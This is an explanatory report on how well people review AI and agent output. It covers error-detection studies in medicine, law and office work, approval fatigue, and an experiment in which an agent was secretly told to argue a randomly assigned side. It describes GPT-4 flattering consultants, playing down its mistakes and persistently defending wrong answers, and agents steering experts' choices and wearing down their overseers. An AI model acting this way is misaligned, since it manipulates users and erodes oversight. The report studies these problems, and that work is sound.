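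Every participant worked under two conditions, each covering half of the sessions. In one, they had the prompt, a list of progress steps and the final output, as in a normal chat interface. In the other, they could also open a graph of the agent's steps, which the researchers' software generated from the trace. They could use the graph to inspect each step's inputs and outputs or run a step again.

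| Task | Error | Correct judgments, chat only | Correct judgments, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen three CVs | Agent accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | Prompt swapped the relevant and irrelevant groups | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Organise a list of books | Prompt left out the separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews | Agent read the old reviews but did not filter them out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

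Participants judged the work correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and in 7 of 23 without it, a statistically significant difference. They also recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with the graph and 78% without it. The graph helped most when the error changed the structure of the work. For example, the absent non-fiction sheet appeared as a missing branch. The graph helped little with the CVs, because the participant still had to recognise that the place was invented.

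In the news and book tasks, the mistake was in the prompt. A reviewer who compares the output only with the prompt will conclude that the agent did as it was told, so she also has to check the output against the purpose of the work.

The researchers also recorded what the participants examined, and whether they cross-checked it by comparing one source of information with another.

| What the participant examined | Chat only | With graph | All sessions |
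|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 0 of 3 | none | 0 of 3 |
| Output only | 1 of 10 | none | 1 of 10 |
| Graph only | not possible | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Output and graph, without comparing them | not possible | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Cross-check | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 | 17 of 23 |

People who looked only at the output often checked that it existed without checking whether it was correct. One participant accepted the faulty CV screening, explaining that the task seemed to have worked because the folder contained three CVs and the final sheet had three entries. Another participant skipped the final sheet because it was long.

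Participants who cross-checked were right more often, both with and without the graph. Without the graph, those who cross-checked were right in 6 of 10 sessions, and the others in 1 of 13. With the graph, the figures were 11 of 13 and 4 of 10. But participants chose how to check, so these differences may not be due to the method alone. Those who cross-checked may have been more careful or had an easier task, and some may have started comparing sources because something already looked wrong. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable, because the researchers decided who got the graph and balanced the order and the tasks.

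Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The study therefore couldn't measure how often cross-checking leads people to reject good work.

### Four ways to correct an error

A reviewer who finds an error can fix it herself, send the work back with comments, start again with a better brief, or change the standing instructions the agent reads before every task. The right choice depends on what caused the error.

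Direct editing works well for the growth figure. She changes 6% to 4% and knows exactly what she has changed, though she still has to look for other passages that rely on the old number. It would work badly for the returns, because she would have to change hundreds of rows by hand and would probably get a few wrong. If the agent rebuilt the spreadsheet later, it might also overwrite her corrections.

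She should send the work back to the agent to correct the returns. Her comment should state the rule ("subtract returns from sales") and not only the symptom, because an agent told only that the kettle figures look wrong may fix only the kettles. She then needs to check that the second draft fixes the error and that the agent didn't change anything else. Comparing the two drafts automatically makes this much quicker than a second full review.

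Restarting makes sense when the problem was in the brief. If the manager wanted advice about online sales and nobody told the agent, most of the draft would have to be replaced. Two of the four errors described in *From Review to Reuse* came from the prompt. A reviewer who sends such work back without correcting the prompt may get the same error again.

These three corrections may not stop the agent from dropping records without a region again next quarter. A standing instruction might, such as one to list those records under "unknown" and report how many there are. Reviewers should test a new instruction before relying on it, perhaps by running the old sales files through the agent again, because a badly worded one can damage every later report.

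People may also want to save and reuse a process they have corrected. In the second half of each session in *From Review to Reuse*, participants did a related task, either by adapting the graph or by writing a new prompt with the old one at hand. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the graph and 13 of 23 with the prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine people preferred the graph, six preferred the prompt, and five said it depended, mostly on how much had to change. They found the graph convenient for adding one step and the prompt better for restructuring the whole task. Only one of the six who preferred prompting would still have chosen it if she had needed to write the prompt from scratch.

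### What one round of expert comments achieved

The freelance marketplace Upwork has measured what happens when experts send agents' work back with comments. In one study, *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, agents revised writing jobs. A later one, *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested agents on 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for, across eight fields. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria for each job, and an agent completed a job only if it met every criterion they had marked as critical or important. An agent that failed could try again with an expert's comments on each criterion.

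| Model | Completed at first attempt | Completed after one round of comments | Share of retried jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Upwork advertises an increase of "up to 70%" in completion. That is the relative gain for GPT-5, which started from a low base. The three models gained between 11 and 14 percentage points.

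Some of even that gain may not come from the comments. An agent that fails once will sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any help, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for this. The experts also commented on the same criteria they then used to grade the second attempt. An office reviewer rarely has such a list, and much of her work is noticing what should be on it.

The gains took considerable expert time. Reviewers spent an average of 20 minutes on each round of comments, according to VentureBeat. If a round fixes about one failed job in five, each additional completed job takes about 100 minutes of expert time. Nine in ten jobs had budgets between $10 and $200, so for many of them, paying for that time would use up most of the fee or exceed it. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, a critical reading of the results, reports that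 runs with human guidance took 14.5 minutes, compared with 3.6 for the agent alone. The 14.5 minutes is less than the average for a single round of comments, so it probably excludes the expert's own work.

The jobs were simple because Upwork had excluded the open-ended and complex work that makes up most of its business. Upwork notes that its measure of completion ignores tone and style, and that a completed job may fall short of a professional's standard. The agents also had no web access and used models from 2025, so current agents would probably finish more of these jobs at the first attempt, leaving fewer but perhaps harder jobs to send back.

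### Working styles among consultants

Many professionals intervene before the AI has finished a draft. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to recommend one of a company's brands and write a memo to its chief executive. All had the same tools and task, and nobody told them how to divide the work with the AI.

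Professionals in one study used AI in three ways. About 60% were what the researchers call cyborgs, who worked with the AI on every part of the task, broke problems into pieces and challenged its answers. Another 14% were centaurs, who kept control of the analysis and used the AI for specific tasks such as learning about an unfamiliar industry or refining their own text. The remaining 27% were self-automators, who handed over the whole task and accepted the results with few or no changes.

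Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs both wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Although cyborgs questioned the AI, some accepted its confident defence of a wrong answer.

The centaurs' better accuracy fits the case for an independent check, because they did most of the thinking themselves, but it doesn't prove that case. The consultants chose their own styles, and the strongest analysts may have been the most inclined to keep control. Candelon and colleagues also rank the styles by accuracy without giving the rates, so the size of the advantage is unclear. GPT-4 is several generations old. A consultant who works with it in conversation also sees much more of the process than one who receives an agent's finished report.

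The styles show that a firm can learn little from counting accepted drafts. A cyborg who argued with the AI through ten versions and a self-automator who took the first one both end up accepting the AI's text, so they may look identical in the firm's records.

### Approving, interrupting and recovering

People can step in early by approving or rejecting an agent's proposed actions, or by interrupting it while it runs. Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Users who approve each action in advance have little reason to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong.

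Anthropic adds that the product's default settings required approval of every action, so some of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their liking. In August 2026, the company made an automatic mode the default on most plans, with a classifier screening the agent's actions instead (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Newer figures on approvals will therefore be hard to compare with these.

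People seem to be more critical of plans than of single steps. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The gap doesn't prove that users approved actions carelessly, since most single actions are probably harmless, and a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind. But a plan is a good place to catch a bad choice. If the market report's plan had included the line "remove records without a region", the manager could have objected before the agent built anything on it.

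Knowledge of the subject also seems to help people recover after something goes wrong. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an AI model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how much each user appeared to know about the task, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who has never written Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script has to enforce.

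The analysis compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, and separated users in software jobs from everyone else. When a session ran into trouble, such as failed tests or repeated attempts, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. A success counted as verified only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for all other groups. Much of the benefit came with moderate knowledge, as about 80% of troubled sessions ended in at least partial success for both intermediate users and experts, compared with 60% for novices.

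Some of this pattern may come from how Anthropic measured expertise. The model judged expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. A session in which the user spots and corrects a mistake is more likely to be counted as an expert's and also more likely to end well. The measure is therefore partly built from what it is supposed to explain, which is a milder form of the flaw in the work that 11 of Ma and colleagues' participants handed in.

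## How many errors do reviewers catch, and why do they miss the rest?

In studies that measured detection rates, reviewers caught between a fifth and almost nine tenths of the errors. To measure this, researchers need to know in advance which items are wrong, so they usually plant errors or use cases with an established answer. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where there is often a reference diagnosis to score against.

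### A classifier that got steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Eighteen were final-year medical students and 19 were residents, though the article calls all 48 physicians. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

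The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors there. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed at random would have caught half, because there were only two possible answers.

Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Their unaided accuracy did not change significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings or tired listeners can't explain the drop in the accuracy of final answers. In the last block, this group's final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's recommendation first. Some of them must have given up correct answers after seeing a wrong recommendation. With 24 people in each group and scores that varied widely, that gap could be due to chance, but answering first seems unlikely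 to help much in this setting.

Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Participants overruled individual recommendations without concluding that the system was failing. That habit would be harmful in an office, because one wrong figure in an agent's spreadsheet is a good reason to check the others more carefully.

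In the first block, by contrast, participants made more harmful corrections than good ones. The AI alone would have scored 90%, but participants scored 81% with its help. They must have overturned about 21% of its correct recommendations if they always caught its one error, or about 10% if they never caught it.

### Wrong advice on scans, cases and notes

Radiologists did worse than this in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, even very experienced readers gave the right rating only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for moderately experienced readers and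 20% for inexperienced ones. All three groups gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct.

Training in using AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with unaltered recommendations.

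Those averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so they understate how much the flawed advice reduced accuracy. If the physicians did as well on the three sound cases as the other group did, they were right on about 62% of the flawed ones. With the trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points between the groups, that estimate would be closer to 54%.

Other results are more encouraging. In a study that *Black Box Warning* summarises, clinicians rejected a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about three quarters of cases, though 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

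Clinicians may have done well at checking their own dictated notes because they could compare the text with what they meant to say, and because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. *For the record* adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot even in these notes.

### Planted errors in law and software

Court records show that people miss some of an AI's errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, a number that grew from year to year. In each case the filer, either a lawyer or a person without one, missed the fabrication. The records don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other fabrications filers caught in time.

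Liu and colleagues also planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, but gave them to AI models instead of lawyers. GPT-5, working as an agent, had a recall of 84.4%, meaning it found about that share of the errors. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. All the models had trouble with the subtler kinds of error. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, was only 55.0%. If the recall and F1 figures describe the same pooled results, about three in five of its alarms were false.

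The software evidence has the same limitation. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on programs with planted bugs. When the prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models accepted only 0.8% of the buggy programs but rejected 16% of the correct ones. If 10 programs in 100 were buggy, the models would catch about 10 and wrongly reject about 14.

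| Study | Who checked what | The errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and students, heart sounds | All 10 recommendations in the last block | 58% |
| Dratsch's experiment, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists, mammograms | 12 of 40 suggestions | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 22 physicians, written cases | 3 of 6 recommendations | Roughly 54% to 62%, estimated |
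| Heart tracings, in *Black Box Warning* | Clinicians, computer readings | False diagnoses of atrial fibrillation | About 75% |
| Dictated notes, in *For the record* | Human reviewers, clinical notes | Speech-recognition errors that mattered clinically | About 88% |
| *From Review to Reuse* | 20 regular AI users, office tasks | One in every agent run | 48% of sessions |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5, legal briefs | Planted citation errors | 84% |
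| *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* | AI models, programs | Planted bugs | 99% |

The human results in the table average about 60%, but that average is not a reliable estimate of how many errors a reviewer will catch, because the studies count different things. A reviewer who finds nine of the ten errors in a report has a 90% detection rate when errors are counted individually, yet the report she approves is still wrong. Guessing also helps more in some studies than in others. It would catch half of the wrong heart-sound recommendations but far fewer of the wrong mammogram ratings, because the mammogram scale has several categories.

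The researchers also chose which errors to plant, and they could have raised most of these detection rates by planting absurd errors or lowered them by planting omissions. Errors were far more common in the studies than a firm would tolerate from an agent in regular use. If people pay less attention when errors are rare, the rates overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in everyday work. But reviewers might catch more when errors have real consequences, since a doctor treating a patient has more reason to check than a volunteer with a recording.

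### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the usual explanation for missed errors, and the mammogram experiment is good evidence for it, because the same readers did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. But the experiment compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with no suggestion. Correct suggestions presumably helped the readers, so the fall from 80% to 20% overstates how much wrong suggestions hurt them compared with reading alone. The ChatGPT-4o trial has the same limitation.

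Other studies include an unaided baseline, and some show that reviewers can do worse with AI advice than without it, even when they are free to reject it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without any. Participants in the last heart-sound block also did worse with the AI than without it.

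*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when checking is harder. Someone weighing the effort of a check against its likely benefit would do the same, so not every error missed this way reflects bias. Trainees and non-specialists also agree with wrong outputs more often. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, in which a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias to about a tenth. But the sample is small, and Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, so it is unclear how much expertise protects specialists outside their own field.

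Seeing a model's explanation doesn't reliably help reviewers catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed patients with rare blood disorders, saw a model's answer and tried again. After a biased answer, their second attempt often failed to improve on the first, and showing them the model's reasoning did not change this. The evidence is weak because the odds ratio of 46 had a confidence interval from 6 to more than 5,800, and because physicians who rightly kept a correct diagnosis would also count as not improving. The physicians also tended to rate the biased answers neutrally or negatively, so some apparently sensed a problem but could not find a better diagnosis.

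Reviewers sometimes miss errors because they don't know where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The other group presumably had similar medical knowledge but had no indication of which recommendations to double-check.

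Doctors don't always adopt what an AI tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which some specialists received material about their patients from a chatbot. A classifier could not tell these specialists' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot much better than chance, so there was no sign of wholesale copying. The trial did not plant errors, so it can't show whether the specialists would have caught them. But it suggests that the experiments may exaggerate how readily doctors adopt an AI's text when they have a patient to examine and their own notes to write.

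### When errors are rare

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in fifty reports will probably read the fifty-first less carefully. Part of the reason is boredom, but when errors are rare, a figure that looks odd is also less likely to be wrong. Suppose that 60% of wrong figures look odd to a reviewer, and so do 10% of correct ones. If half of the figures are wrong, an odd-looking figure has an 86% chance of being an error. If 2% are wrong, the chance falls to 11%, and she will investigate about eight correct figures for every error she finds. She may reasonably stop investigating, and her detection rate then drops even though she can still see which figures look odd.

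The studies in the table can't confirm this, because errors were common in all of them and became more common during the heart-sound experiment. The idea that people stop paying attention to a reliable system rests mainly on older research, such as studies of operators supervising several unmanned vehicles. A lawyer reading her hundredth agent-drafted contract may plausibly behave in a similar way, but testing this would require planting a few errors among hundreds of good contracts.

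### Fluent drafts and first impressions

Readers often take good writing as a sign of careful work. That is a fair rule of thumb for human authors, since someone who writes clearly about a case has usually understood it. But an AI can write just as clearly about a case it has misread.

Researchers at Dartmouth studied 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care physicians, using a tool they built to compare AI-drafted replies with real ones. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the study as the first large one of its kind. The drafts often missed clinical context. In Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, says that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Because the study measures the quality of the drafts, it doesn't show how many errors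 a physician would catch. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 study of AI-drafted patient messages by Biro and colleagues as part of the earlier evidence that physicians do not reliably correct such errors.

Public defenders describe the same difficulty in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). One had used the AI tools of two large legal databases and found that they often cite real cases for principles the cases do not support. For example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence might answer that the courts are split and cite a case that does not support that answer. A lawyer has to read the case to catch this kind of error, whereas an invented case is easy to catch because a search for it finds nothing.

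Fluency itself may make people miss errors, but this is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that none of the clinical studies it identified had tested directly. Some support comes from studies outside medicine, in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A controlled test would put the same error into a polished draft and a clumsy one.

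Anchoring, which auditors know from management's estimates, could produce the same result even if reviewers had no trust in machines. A reviewer who reads "the market grew by 6%" may adjust too little from that figure, whether it came from an AI or a colleague. If anchoring were the only cause, people who wrote down their own answer first should have been less influenced by the AI, but in the heart-sound experiment they were not.

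Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell before their trust in the AI did, even though their unaided accuracy held steady. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that, because participants had been told the system was 96% accurate, they took its disagreement as a sign that they were getting worse. Even a reviewer who has already formed her own view can abandon it because she believes the AI is accurate.

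### Volume and fatigue

*For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, and on a bad day she will be tempted to cut that to half an hour.

Agents' requests for approval can add up in a similar way. Developers speak of "approval fatigue" when they have clicked "yes" so often that they no longer read the question. Evidence from hospitals is older and firmer, since clinicians have long received frequent computer warnings about drugs and doses, many of them unimportant. False warnings can also do harm directly. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

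Fatigue does little to explain the missed errors in these experiments. The heart-sound participants showed no measurable fatigue from forty short recordings with a break in the middle, and six cases in 75 minutes is a comfortable pace. People missed many errors even when they were fresh and had time to think, so they are unlikely to do better over a long working day.

### When the model argues back

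A reviewer who doubts an answer can ask the AI to justify it. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues at Harvard and Warwick studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who did this with GPT-4. The task was to recommend one of a company's brands, as in Candelon and colleagues' experiment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. Walsh, writing for MIT's business school in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the model defended its recommendation more forcefully as the consultants pushed harder.

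GPT-4 first answered the consultant's doubts with more statistics and supporting detail. If she persisted, it apologised, flattered her and promised to be thorough, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider range of tactics, such as playing down its mistakes, showing its calculations, citing precise-looking figures, or writing "we" as though the two were working together. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

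Walsh reports 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. Both figures could be right if 244 consultants took part in the whole experiment, as Candelon and colleagues report, and 72 of them tried to validate the model's output. Neither Walsh nor Stackpole reports how many consultants switched to a wrong answer because of the model's arguments, so the study is better evidence of what GPT-4 did than of how well its arguments worked.

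Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, points out that the model dates from 2023, doubts that the task has a correct answer, and says he too might defend his solution if a professor challenged it. Candelon and colleagues did score the consultants against one correct brand, but the right answer to a business case is much less certain than a biopsy result. Downes's last objection also seems fair, because a competent colleague would defend a good answer under questioning.

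A reviewer can learn almost nothing from the model's defence of its answer. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right, and that it defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A firm defence then raises the chance that the answer is right from 70% to 71%. A model that gives in whenever someone objects would be no more useful. Questioning the model is only what auditors call inquiry, and the consultant would have learned more by opening the company's sales figures than by asking GPT-4 for a fourth explanation of them. It is unclear whether current models argue in the same way, and this probably varies by model.

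### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, goes further than these explanations by arguing that overseeing an agent gradually damages the abilities that oversight needs. The user has to pursue her own goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than she can read them. She falls back on quick judgements, loses track of what the agent is doing and, over time, loses some of the skill needed to notice a mistake.

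Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success and train on it, the next model learns to write more of the fluent summaries that tired users approve. This can happen without anyone intending it, because approval is much easier to measure than careful scrutiny.

Some of the paper's evidence does concern agents. In one study, experienced developers who supervised coding agents assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also felt distant from the code they had to review. Another study, "I'm not reading all of that", examined software engineers' engagement with coding agents. The paper's evidence for boredom and approval fatigue comes partly from a blog post, an anonymous Reddit post and an online encyclopedia whose author is unknown. These sources are useful as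 early signs, but they can't show how common the problem is.

Most of the evidence that oversight declines over time comes from research on systems other than AI agents. In 1983, Bainbridge described the "irony of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Work on operators who had fallen "out of the loop" dates from 1995. More recent findings concern chatbots or medical AI, including a measurement of brain activity in people who wrote essays with an AI's help. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the paper calls it "potential". Direct evidence that "oversight degrades the overseer" would have to come from a study that followed the same people over months of supervising agents.

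The older research applies more strongly to approving an agent's actions while it runs than to checking its finished work. Someone approving actions is in much the same position as a plant operator, who has to know what is going on and react before the damage is done. A reviewer with a finished market report can take a break and reopen the sales files later, so a lapse of attention does little harm.

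Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that users judge the pages a search engine returns but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. There are some signs of adaptation, though. For example, Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent interrupt it more often than beginners do. This doesn't settle the matter, because they may not be interrupting at the right moments.

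### What is a fair baseline?

How bad a detection rate of 58% is depends on the alternative. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for success, that the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants did no better than the AI alone in the opening block, when the AI was good, and did worse than a person alone once it had become unreliable.

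Neither standard covers the ordinary case in which a manager reviews a junior colleague's report. People miss errors in these reviews too, often because nobody expects them to look. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written and human peer reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. One AI reviewer read a paper's code and reported a fault that, if real, made the core data wrong. The scientist who assessed this said a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code. In ordinary peer review, humans may catch almost no errors hidden in code, though comments like this are not a measurement. Some of the scientists also used Claude Code to check whether the AI reviewers' claims were valid, which makes the human baseline harder to establish.

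Bad advice from colleagues is also a problem. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. It notes that no one can regulate the advice physicians give each other, but designers can at least change how an AI presents its advice. An experiment could separate the effect of the source from the effect of the error by giving all reviewers the same drafts with the same planted mistakes and telling half of the reviewers that a colleague wrote the drafts.

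Colleagues and agents differ in how much a reviewer knows about their weaknesses. A manager who has worked with an analyst for three years knows that he is careful with numbers and careless with dates, so she checks the dates. He may also tell her that he wasn't sure what to do with the records that had no region. A manager who is new to an agent doesn't know where it tends to make mistakes, and its report looks equally polished on every page.

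## Who decides when the question has no single right answer?

Suppose a reviewer has corrected every error in the appliance maker's market report. The report still ranks the regions by sales growth, which favours the south. If the agent had ranked them by profit, it would have recommended the north. Neither ranking is a mistake, so a reviewer looking for mistakes has no reason to question the one the agent used. The company may then expand in the south because of a choice that none of its staff made.

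Studies of detection rates, including those on automation bias, can't cover choices with no single right answer because they need one to score against. In *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's researchers used coin flips to test the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

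### The farm cooperative

*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a programme or treatment. Each used Claude Code to analyse data about a fictional farm cooperative. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the task in most detail. The cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and about 40% had signed up. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3–4% and otherwise close it, but had not defined productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could recommend anything.

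| Decision | One option | The other option | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms count equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time | Comparing levels, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
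| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The full membership | 81% |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to reverse the recommendation. Suppose nine small farms each produce 5% more because of the service, and one large farm, which grows half of the total crop, gains nothing. The average farm gains 4.5%, but the cooperative's harvest grows by only 2.5%. The service passes the board's test if every farm counts equally but fails if farms count by production. More data can't settle which weighting is right, because that depends on whether the board cares more about its members or its harvest.

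For each participant, a coin flip decided which side the agent would favour on each of the four decisions and on the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat that side as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that point and argue for it as well as the data allowed. The agent was told not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly went against its assigned side. Because the side was random, it carried no information about what suited the cooperative.

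### Which side the analysts took

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The main registered measure was how much more often participants chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). The two figures are consistent. If the agent's preference determined 72% of the decisions and participants ignored it on the other 28%, they would still agree with it by chance on half of those, which gives 86%.

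The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller. When the agent favoured expanding the service, 54% of participants recommended expansion, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closure. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's lean also made participants an estimated 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted, but this wasn't significant either (p = 0.110). With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so these results are weak evidence that participants resisted the agent when making their final recommendation.

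By then, analysts also had less left to decide, because the recommendation depended mostly on whether their estimate passed the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent favored in the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. If a firm leaves the analysis to an agent and only the final decision to a person, that person may therefore have very little left to decide.

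Analysts who had already stated a preference often gave it up when the agent disagreed. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. When the agent disagreed, 60% switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. The estimated difference of 53 points is highly significant, but if the coin split these cases about evenly between agreement and disagreement, the 60% represents only about a dozen switches. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan for the agent to carry out. The agent argued for a different approach on two of the decisions, and he replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

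Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent gave its opinion first on 77% of the decisions, so participants usually had not stated a view that it could overturn. On 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

### How they explained their choices

After the task, participants answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. Although 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had set the agent's position in advance.

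These figures don't show that the analysts were hiding anything. An analyst asked why she compared changes over time will usually give a statistical reason rather than say who suggested it. The arguments for a standard method are also limited, so some participants would probably have given the same ones without an agent. Still, the answers would badly mislead a manager who used them to work out who made the decisions. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals only part of its influence.

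People can fail to mention an influence like this even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents relied on those prices as heavily as the students did. The students admitted it, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

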